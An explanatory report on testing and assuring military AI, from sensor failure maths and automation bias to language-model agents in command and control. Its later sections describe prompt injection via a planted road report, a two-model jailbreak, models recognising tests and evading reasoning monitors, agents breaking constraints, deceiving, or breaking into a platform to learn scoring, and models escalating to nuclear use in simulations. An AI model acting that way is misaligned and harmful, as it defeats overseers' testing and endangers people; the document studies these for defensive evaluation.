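Engineers often simplify the AND formula to P(A) × P(B), which is correct only if the failures are independent. If two laser sensors each fail in one encounter in 1,000, the simplified formula gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from dust that blinds both (a common-cause failure), the sensors fail together in about one encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

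The methods therefore need named failure modes, a rate for each, and knowledge of how failures depend on each other. For a brake hose, engineers can get these from the records of earlier hoses. When a detector misses a soldier in tall grass by giving them a score of 0.02, nothing has broken, so the computer's self-test finds no fault. Engineers can enter "misses a person" in the worksheet, but they can't list every cause or give one rate that holds in all conditions.

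*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) lists 31 root causes for failures of learned functions, including mislabelled data, missing rare examples and operators who trust the system too much. With at least 15 weapon functions, there are at least 465 combinations of cause and function to assess. The list is a useful reminder, but it gives no probabilities, and some causes overlap. For example, a dataset with no images of people lying down both lacks rare examples and fails to represent operations.

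One cause can also lead to opposite accidents. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) includes failure trees for air and missile defence in which flawed training data could contribute both to a hostile attack getting through and to an attack on someone who is not hostile. Correcting the system to prevent one of these accidents may make the other more likely.

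### One missed detection, from camera to brakes

Suppose the vehicle's designers add a tracker, a short hand-written program between the detector and the braking function. If the detector gave false alarms in 1% of frames, it would produce about 360 an hour, and the vehicle would keep stopping. The tracker therefore reports a person only after detections in three consecutive frames. If false alarms occur independently, this reduces them to about one every 28 hours. If the detector then loses the person, the tracker keeps estimating their position for half a second, so short gaps do no harm.

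The same rule makes other misses worse. Suppose the detector finds a soldier lying in tall grass in only 30% of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The camera takes about 20 frames between the point where he comes into view and the vehicle's stopping distance. Without the tracker, at least one detection would reach the braking function in 99.9% of such approaches. Three consecutive detections occur in only about 31%. In the other 69%, the vehicle can't stop in time, although every part might pass its own test:

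| Part | What happens | Result of testing the part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Takes sharp images of the soldier | Pass |
| Detector | Finds him in some frames, but not in three in a row | Pass, if average recall is high enough |
| Tracker | Discards the isolated detections as false alarms | Pass |
| Braking function | Receives no report in time, so does not brake in time | Pass |
| Brakes | Receive no command in time | Pass |

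Delays can add up in the same way. A detector that first finds a person at 8 metres meets a requirement of 7.5 metres. The tracker needs two more frames, during which the vehicle travels 1.2 metres, so the braking function receives the detection when the person is 6.8 metres away. After the usual half-second delay, 3.8 metres remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the person at about 2.4 metres per second.

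A correct detection can also cause an error in a later component. Suppose the braking function estimates distance from the height of the detector's box. A box 57 pixels tall gives an estimate of 15 metres, which is right if the person is fully visible. But if a wall hides the person's lower half, the box is that tall when the person is only 7.5 metres away. The vehicle then brakes too late, even though the detector correctly marked everything visible.

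Engineers can find these faults by recording the detector's real outputs, including its mistakes, and running them through the tracker and braking function. Bench tests with clean simulated detections would miss all three.

### The operator as a safeguard

A remote operator who watches the vehicle's camera could stop it when the detector misses someone. If the detector misses 2% of people and the operator catches 90% of those misses, both miss 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of people. If the operator catches only half, both miss 0.02 × 0.50 = 1%. A fleet that encounters 100,000 people a year would then miss 1,000 of them instead of 200.

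A separate test of the operator can't show which figure is right. Suppose an operator watches 10,000 recorded encounters without the detector's help:

| | Operator notices the person | Operator misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the person | 8,900 | 900 |
| Detector misses the person | 100 | 100 |

The operator notices 90% of people overall but only half of those the detector misses. This can easily happen, because a soldier in tall grass is hard for both to see, especially if both depend on the same camera. If an engineer knows only that the detector misses 2% of people and the operator misses 10%, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

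### Experiments on automation bias

Working with a detector can also change how well the operator watches. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. People may follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission), as when an operator overlooks a soldier the detector did not mark.

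*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

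In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had much more knowledge and experience of AI.

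Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, they counted 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The count may therefore include trials in which cadets kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

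The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the description did not make the advice more likely to be right. A good test report could make operators less likely to question a system in situations the tests missed.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. The task was more uncertain than the cadets' easier rounds, and people who can't check an answer themselves have more reason to accept advice.

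The cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An army therefore can't use its error rates to estimate how many of the people missed by a detector an operator would catch. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better detector could therefore cause the detector and operator together to miss more people. If the detector's miss rate falls from 2% to 1% but the operator's catch rate falls from 90% to 75%, the share of people both miss rises from 0.2% to 0.25%.

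### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software, which used programmed rules and no machine learning, misclassified the aircraft, and the operators did not stop the engagements, although they could have.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the Army Research Laboratory, reviews how the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who use them.) Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

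The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and sometimes had only a weak link to their own headquarters. They followed a largely automatic procedure suited to a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, the batteries faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 friendly flights.

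Two losses in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test of the classification software. But there were so few real missiles that two of the 11 targets US batteries engaged, or 18%, were friendly.

Human approval did not prevent the losses. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft. The paper also describes the opposite error, made by the crew of the USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

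Operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot misclassified targets. Neither software updates nor operator training fully addressed the problem. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors but never tested the assumption.

Similar failures were still frequent in a later operational test of software meant to correct the problems from Iraq. Hawley found that testers treated the operators' effect on performance as a secondary issue that questionnaires could mostly cover. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, which made it harder to judge the new software.

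### Hazard analysis for two delivery robots

Nagy and Sivapragasam adapted functional hazard analysis to learned functions for their fictional system of two delivery robots. They added three columns to the worksheet to record whether a function is learned, whether it needs to be, and whether it needs to act without a check.

A function scores one point if its developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they build it from a sample of the cases it will meet. Any score above zero calls for further analysis. For the network that recognises the recipient, the worksheet might contain:

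| Column | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A robot gives its package to the wrong person |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Is the function learned? | Score 2: its training images are mostly synthetic and show only a sample of possible surroundings |
| Does it need to be? | Yes: nobody can write rules that recognise a person from the side in rain or darkness |
| Does it need to act without a check? | No: an operator could confirm the recipient first |

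Almost any algorithm fitted to data scores at least one point, even a straight line through measurements, so the score doesn't measure danger. But developers must still justify a learned function before they build the system around it.

The example also includes a hazard that an analysis of the recognition network alone would miss. The recipient leaves after receiving one package. If an obstacle delays the other robot, it may arrive after the recipient has left and give its package to someone who looks like the recipient from the side. Engineers therefore have to analyse the robots' timing and recognition together.

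Nagy and Miller extended the example with interdependence analysis. For each task, analysts colour-code how well the machine and the human can each do it. They also work out how the human could observe, predict or direct the machine, and look for tasks with only one path to success. The proposed control screen lets an operator take over a robot, check the recipient visually, cancel the delivery, or replace learned navigation with a conventional method.

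Nagy and Miller argue that human involvement lowers a function's criticality and so removes the need for an impractical code check. The argument is weak without measurements of what operators catch. The colour ratings are subjective, and an operator who checks a blurred side view in the rain sees the same poor image as the network. Under MIL-STD-882E, the ability to intervene doesn't by itself remove the need for code analysis when a hazard is catastrophic. A coded radio tag carried by the recipient would be a more independent check, because it doesn't depend on anyone's appearance.

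### Limits enforced while the system runs

A run-time safeguard monitors a learned component in operation and takes over when the system approaches a limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can bring the system to a safe state. On the supply vehicle, a short program could continually adjust the speed limit so that the vehicle can always stop within the distance its laser sensors report as clear. The limit would be about 4.6 metres per second with 5 metres clear and about 2.5 metres per second with 2 metres clear. Engineers can check this rule for every speed and distance without knowing anything about the detector.

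The rule protects a soldier only if the lasers register him as an obstacle, so testers should test the lasers on the encounters that the detector missed. If the detector misses 2% of people, and the lasers miss 5% of people in general but 40% of those the detector misses, the combined miss rate is 0.8%. Multiplying the two general rates would give only 0.1%.

The guidebook warns that safe limits are hard to define for a complex system, and that the safeguard uses computing power and needs its own verification. The safeguard also lets testers try more demanding manoeuvres, but it can hide how often the learned component fails. If the vehicle completes 1,000 encounters without a collision, but the safeguard prevented a collision in 15 of them, the test report should record those 15 interventions as failures of the normal driving system.

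### Accidents without a failed part

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents in which no part breaks. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. Next, they identify commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and finally they work out how each could come about. For the vehicle's brakes, unsafe commands fall into four groups:

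- **Missing:** the vehicle does not brake for a person in its path.
- **Unwanted:** the vehicle brakes sharply for a shadow, and the truck behind runs into it.
- **Badly timed:** the vehicle brakes only after the tracker has confirmed a person at 6.8 metres.
- **Too short or too long:** the vehicle stops just in front of a soldier lying down, who is now below the camera's view. After half a second, the tracker drops him, and the vehicle releases its brakes and drives on.

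In the last example, the detector can't detect the soldier, the tracker applies its rule and the brakes respond correctly to their command. No part is broken, so a list of broken parts would not reveal the risk of this accident. The designers could prevent it by keeping the brakes on until another sensor or a person confirms that the path is clear.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the human and the autonomous system were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might have been dangerous.

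This is good evidence that the earlier reviews missed problems, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than another expert review would. According to the guidebook, results vary widely with the team's skill, and the method doesn't produce probabilities. Engineers still need trials to find out how often an unsafe command occurs.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

The guidebook recommends measuring what operators perceive, understand and expect to happen next, how quickly they respond, and how clear handovers are. These measures help explain poor results. For a safety claim about the supply vehicle, the most important figure is the share of the detector's misses that the operator catches early enough to stop the vehicle.

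Testers need relatively few misses to tell a good safeguard from a poor one. Operators who catch 90% of misses will catch at least 24 out of 30 about 97% of the time, while operators who catch only half will do so less than 0.1% of the time. This calculation assumes independent cases, so the test should use many different scenes and several operators.

The test also has to use real misses. If testers simulate a miss by deleting the detector's report of someone standing in daylight, most operators will see the person and the safeguard will appear to work. Operators may spot a much smaller share of the soldiers in recordings where the detector actually overlooked them.

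Misses should be as rare in the test as in service. At a miss rate of 2%, testers would need about 1,500 encounters to get 30 misses. If they fitted 30 misses into 100 encounters to save time, operators would soon expect them and watch more closely than on an ordinary shift. Testers can replay long recorded journeys in a simulator instead, provided the operators have the same screens, delays and other duties as in the field.

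Some operators should watch the same journeys without the detector. If they notice more of the people in the difficult recordings than the operators who use it, the detector is making its users less watchful. Everyone in the test needs the training that ordinary units will receive. If they get less, testers may blame the system for the operators' inexperience, as could have happened in the later Patriot test. If they get more, testers may approve a safeguard that ordinary units can't provide.

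## Language models and agents in command and control

Armed forces now use language models and agents in command and control, the work of directing forces in a mission. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and it can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. An agent is a language model joined to tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps. A language model's failures can be harder to define than a missed pedestrian, because testers often can't mark its work as simply right or wrong.

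### Maven and Agent Network

The Pentagon's Maven project began in 2017 and finds objects in images and video, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, now does much more. The department's AI chief has said that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

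During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. It generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

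After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026. In September it was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said that the Pentagon had already replaced them with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

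Sankar's company supplies the system, and he may mean only that work continued without interruption. Sheng and Lu found that even an update from the same developer can introduce new errors while raising average accuracy, and a change of developer could alter behaviour more. Experience with Claude in Iran is therefore weak evidence of how its successors will behave. Testers could check whether switching models changed the output by running the old and new models on the same past requests and comparing the results case by case.

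In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system that relies on agents. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department had planned initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, for July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

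### No manual for generative AI

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text and plans. This had not changed by July 2026, a month after the announcement of Agent Network, according to the Department of War's official list.

These systems still need operational testing despite the exclusion, because the Department of Defense's general instruction on it still applies. But testers have to work out for themselves what a sufficient test would be. The department's guidebook on developmental testing at least names two relevant subjects: emergent behaviour (behaviour that appears only when parts work together) and calibrated trust (reliance that matches a system's real performance).

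Extending the manual would take more than deleting the exclusion. For example, the manual requires independent test data that share no item with the training data. A programme can check this for the supply vehicle's detector if the developers hand over their images, but it can hardly do so for a commercial language model, whose developer may have trained it on much of the public internet and may not disclose the details.

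Testers also have little time. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading new models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, since operators avoid systems whose weaknesses are unknown. They also warn of the opposite danger, automation bias, in which operators trust the models too much because they present recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates.

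### From a single answer to a whole run

Suppose the army uses an agent to plan convoys for its supply vehicles. An officer asks for a route that reaches a forward base by 06:00. The agent reads road reports, queries a weather service, asks a second agent to calculate the fuel and drafts the orders. Testers should evaluate this whole sequence of steps, which Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) call a trajectory in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. A tester who checked only the final route would not notice if the agent had sent draft orders to a unit before the officer approved them.

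When a language model proposes a route, several answers may be acceptable, and two experienced officers may disagree about which is best, so testers have no single correct answer to compare with the output. Testers also can't try every possible run of an agent. If it chooses among ten tools at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, even before counting the different inputs it could write to each one.

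The same request can also lead to different plans. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which results varied even with settings that users expect to remove the randomness. If each of an agent's steps were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any error spoiled the plan, 82% of 20-step runs and 61% of 50-step runs would succeed. In practice, steps affect each other. The agent may correct a mistake, or an early mistake may cause several more, so testers can't calculate the success rate of whole runs from tests of single steps.

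An agent also chooses some of its own inputs. Testers might close the main road to see how the plan changes. If the agent then consults a drone feed it had ignored before, the testers can't easily tell whether the closure or the new information changed the plan. Engineers may also connect more databases or agents after the test, which gives the agent actions that nobody has tested.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any software update. If the agent recorded last week that a bridge was closed, it may keep avoiding the bridge after engineers have reopened it. The model, the code and the request are the same as in the test, so version control shows no change. Clearing the memory before every run would prevent this, but it would also delete information that officers want the agent to keep.

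A language model receives both its orders and the documents it retrieves as text, so it may follow instructions that appear in the documents. An enemy could insert a sentence into a public road report telling planning systems to send all convoys through a particular village. The report would still pass a check of its format and length, and the enemy would need no access to the model. Testers have to plant such sentences in realistic documents and observe what the agent does.

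### Eight assumptions behind current tests

Richard and colleagues examined how well existing test methods suit such agents. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. They counted a practice if its description made clear what it examined, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, and three stages: tests of components, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring in service. The researchers also interviewed a dozen specialists.

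For each method, they identified what it presupposes about the system being tested. The result was eight assumptions in four clusters:

| Cluster | Assumption | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide the relevant behaviour into classes | The agent composes new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
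| Specifiability | The connected systems are fixed before deployment | Tools and other agents can join later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Differences build up from step to step, and memory links runs |
| Stability | Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities |
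| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text, which no specification fixes |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | The system changes, and may act faster than the operator can follow |

Several of these assumptions also fail for the vehicle's detector, but a detector with frozen weights doesn't select its own inputs, retain memory of earlier ones or change the priority of its goals.

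One of the study's five command scenarios concerns a group of ships. An agent combines data from radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allies into a shared picture of the area, and decides which sources to query to fill the gaps it finds. How complete the picture is therefore depends partly on the agent's judgement of what is missing. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on its earlier inferences together with the observations, without marking which is which. The officer might mistake a guess about a submarine's position for a sonar contact. The software hasn't changed since approval, so current practice doesn't call for a new test.

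In another scenario, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of operations. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and moving the unit that screens the main attack one hour before the attack begins. A tester using equivalence partitioning might put both proposals in the class "reassign one unit" and check only the harmless one. The agent also produces proposals as fast as events change, so officers have the least time to examine each one when the fighting is most intense. If they approve nearly everything, the agent in effect makes the decisions. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record how often operators reject recommendations, and why.

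The study contains no experiments with agents. The researchers inferred most of the strain on test methods from how agents and the methods work. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Formal documents also do not fully reflect what experienced test teams do. The researchers chose the interviewees through personal contacts. The inference is strong for memory, since an agent that acts on what it remembers can change between tests. It is weaker on how often such changes do harm, which only trials can show.

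Some of the experiments that the study cites support its concerns. In one by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it shows that two models that pass a safety test separately may fail it together. In other experiments, which put models under pressure to achieve a result, many leading models broke their constraints or took deceptive steps, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

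### General benchmarks as evidence

Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A programme with 30 days to adopt a model may be tempted to rely on these scores.

Test questions can leak into a language model's training data, because benchmark questions and answers often circulate on the internet, where developers collect training text. Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions have leaked, and a model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. It scores 70.5% overall, but 60% is a better guide to how it will do on new questions of similar difficulty. Testers who can't see the training data don't know which 300 questions to remove.

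The obvious remedy for leaks is to keep test questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, has introduced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. This should reduce leaks, provided that developers don't receive repeated scores on the same questions.

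General benchmarks also match military tasks poorly. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark for invented information, on which leading models gave false answers to between roughly 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they made up an answer up to 94% of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so these rates describe older models. It also doesn't test whether the convoy agent can weigh two conflicting reports about a bridge, or ask the officer when neither is reliable. An army would learn more by testing the agent on the army's own past planning requests, if several officers had independently judged the possible answers.

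### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume that a system will behave in service as it does in the test. A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), a document describing the model's tests and risks, reports more signs of such recognition than in an earlier model. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

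If an agent can recognise tests, the results could greatly understate how often it fails. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real runs and 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in a test it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will break the rule in only 1% of them, a fifth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this error.

Agents can also interfere with a test. Richard and colleagues cite failures in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In OpenAI's case, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. A test team therefore has to keep its scoring program and answers out of the agent's reach, and check afterwards that the agent didn't find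 another way to reach them.

Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by replaying real requests with the usual data, delays and interruptions. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and should report runs with such remarks separately. The agent may still have recognised the test in the other runs, because its written reasoning may leave out things that affect its behaviour.

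### Language models in simulated crises

Crisis simulations come closer to military decisions than general benchmarks do. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each lead a fictional country for 14 turns. In every turn, the copies exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which started with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

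Newer models also escalated in a different simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. This experiment and the earlier one used different rules, so their results can't show whether models have become more aggressive. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models.

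Neither experiment shows how Maven or Agent Network would behave. The models had a head of government's authority, whereas the Pentagon's systems are supposed to offer options to officers. The choice of actions and the wording of the scenario can also make a model more likely to escalate, and a model may treat a fictional war as a game. But testers could use the same method to give a planning agent the same crisis 100 times and count how often its options leave out any way to reduce the tension. This matters because a commander who sees only three kinds of attack is choosing from options the agent has already narrowed.

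### Narrower claims in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument linking evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For agents, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak point, because the system in the field may no longer match the one in the test. They found no support in the public record for broad claims about a whole system's behaviour. They propose ten narrower claims instead:

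| Subject | Claim | What testers would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Bounded mission | The agent has a limited role in a stated context |
| Specifiability | Correct runs | They can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Specifiability | Executable constraints | Rules block forbidden actions before they take effect |
| Stability | Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
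| Stability | Diagnosis | They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified |
| Stability | Correction | A correction reaches everything that depends on the wrong information in time |
| Composability | Composition | They have measured and explained how the whole differs from its parts |
| Composability | Interfaces | They can observe what the agents pass to each other |
| Composability | Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and follow its spread |
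| Composability | Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the combined system |

None of the ten fully covers human supervision, because the study left this for later research. A programme that relies on an officer's approval still has to measure how many bad plans officers catch.

The claims also don't set an acceptable level of risk, which the study leaves to the official who approves the system. Khlaaf and Myers West would see a danger in this. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers have adopted terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but loosened their meaning, and that language models in defence must meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable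 ways. Their objection is a useful check on any assurance case for an agent, since evidence that the convoy agent's error rate is stable, for instance, doesn't show that the rate is low enough.

**Bounded missions.** The army could approve the convoy agent only to propose routes in one district, for at most 20 vehicles, using four named data sources. Testers could then sample situations within these limits. Developers of automated cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed. Military limits are harder to define because an enemy can change conditions inside the district with jamming or false reports. The army would also have to enforce the limits, because an agent that can reach a fifth data source may eventually use it.

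Engineers can log every source, message and tool call, then check each run against simple rules, such as that the agent must read the latest road report before it proposes a route and must not send an order before approval. These rules work even when the agent's wording differs between runs, but they can't show whether it drew a sensible conclusion from the report.

Some teams use a second language model to judge an agent's performance. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on all types of task. In another experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased the judges' false positives by up to 90%. An agent that explains a bad plan persuasively could therefore pass. Model judges are useful for choosing which runs people should examine, but not for certifying an agent.

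A short conventional program, or checker, between an agent and its tools can block forbidden actions. It provides much stronger evidence that the agent will stay within its limits than good behaviour in trials does. Even after 299 independent runs without a violation, an agent might still break a rule in one run in 100. A correct checker blocks every violation it can recognise, and engineers can test its code with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

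A rule might require a commander's approval before anyone moves a unit that is screening an attack. An automated checker can apply this rule only if its database lists the unit's current task correctly. It can't apply an instruction such as "do not expose the main attack" until someone translates the phrase into conditions that a program can test.

Testers can measure how much an agent's plans vary between runs by giving it the same request many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory. This gives them a baseline for later comparisons. Suppose the agent chose the northern route in 70 of 100 runs before approval, and in 55 of 100 after two months of use. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. With 20 runs each, the same proportions give 14 and 11, and chance alone would produce such a difference about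 40% of the time.

Small samples also weaken many claims about teams of agents. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, which found that seven had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. A programme that adopts one of these methods because it scored slightly better may be relying on a difference due to chance.

An approval for a frozen detector can last until someone declares a change. An approval for an agent with memory should also end after a fixed period, when engineers add a tool or another agent, or when the agent's behaviour moves outside the measured range. The convoy agent's approval might last 90 days. During that time, the army could keep a frozen copy of the approved version, with its original memory, and give it a sample of the requests the working agent receives. If the two agents' plans begin to differ by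 more than the baseline, the working agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause.

The difference may be an improvement, since the working agent may have learned that a bridge can't carry heavy trucks, so someone has to examine the runs to decide. If the remembered fact is wrong, deleting it may not be enough, because the agent may have copied it into summaries, shared it with the fuel agent or used it in plans that are still active. Nobody has established how large a difference should end an approval. The army should at least keep comparing the agent with the approved copy rather than last month's version, because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow deterioration.

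## Who tests, with what access, and who accepts the risk

A good test method helps only if somebody has the time, data and authority to use it. The company that trained the supply vehicle's detector knows most about its weaknesses, while the official who accepts the risk may see only a summary. Even if everyone between them follows the rules, the most important result can fail to reach that official.

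### Readiness levels

Programmes rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that this scale suits hardware and that a technology moves up it mainly by meeting integration milestones. A detector can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on images unlike its training data. The scale doesn't explicitly cover the quality of that data.

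Suppose the supply vehicle drives through an exercise village, meets 20 people and stops for all of them. The programme can then report level 7. But even if the encounters were independent and typical of service, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that the vehicle fails to stop in fewer than about 14% of encounters. The drive is better evidence about the gearbox, because the gearbox will work in much the same way in the next village.

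The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that design and code reviews, which are also common milestones, may reveal little about whether a learned function is safe. For software in general, it recommends evidence that a computer can verify rather than documents that people check by hand. For instance, the detector's supplier could deliver a program that lets the army test the detector on the army's own images, rather than a written summary of results.

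Browne and Bailey propose adding five criteria to the scale: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would have to reach a minimum on each, so a smooth demonstration could not make up for poor data. They admit that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, so a programme in a hurry could set a low minimum.

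### From the contract to risk acceptance

Suppose the vehicle's contract requires 90% recall on test images that the supplier chooses, and lets the supplier withhold its images and weights. As in the earlier recall example, the detector finds 98% of the people standing in those images but only 30% of those lying down, or 91.2% overall. The supplier reports only the overall figure because the contract requires nothing else.

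| Who signs | What they approve | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test manager | Delivery of the detector | All the images and results | The army's planned routes and likely enemy |
| Programme manager | Payment and readiness level 7 | The 91.2% and a successful demonstration | Recall for people lying down |
| Safety engineer | The hazard assessment | Overall miss rates for the detector and the laser sensors | Which people the detector missed |
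| Operational tester | The findings on effectiveness and suitability | The whole vehicle in a limited number of trials | Which weaknesses the supplier already knows about |
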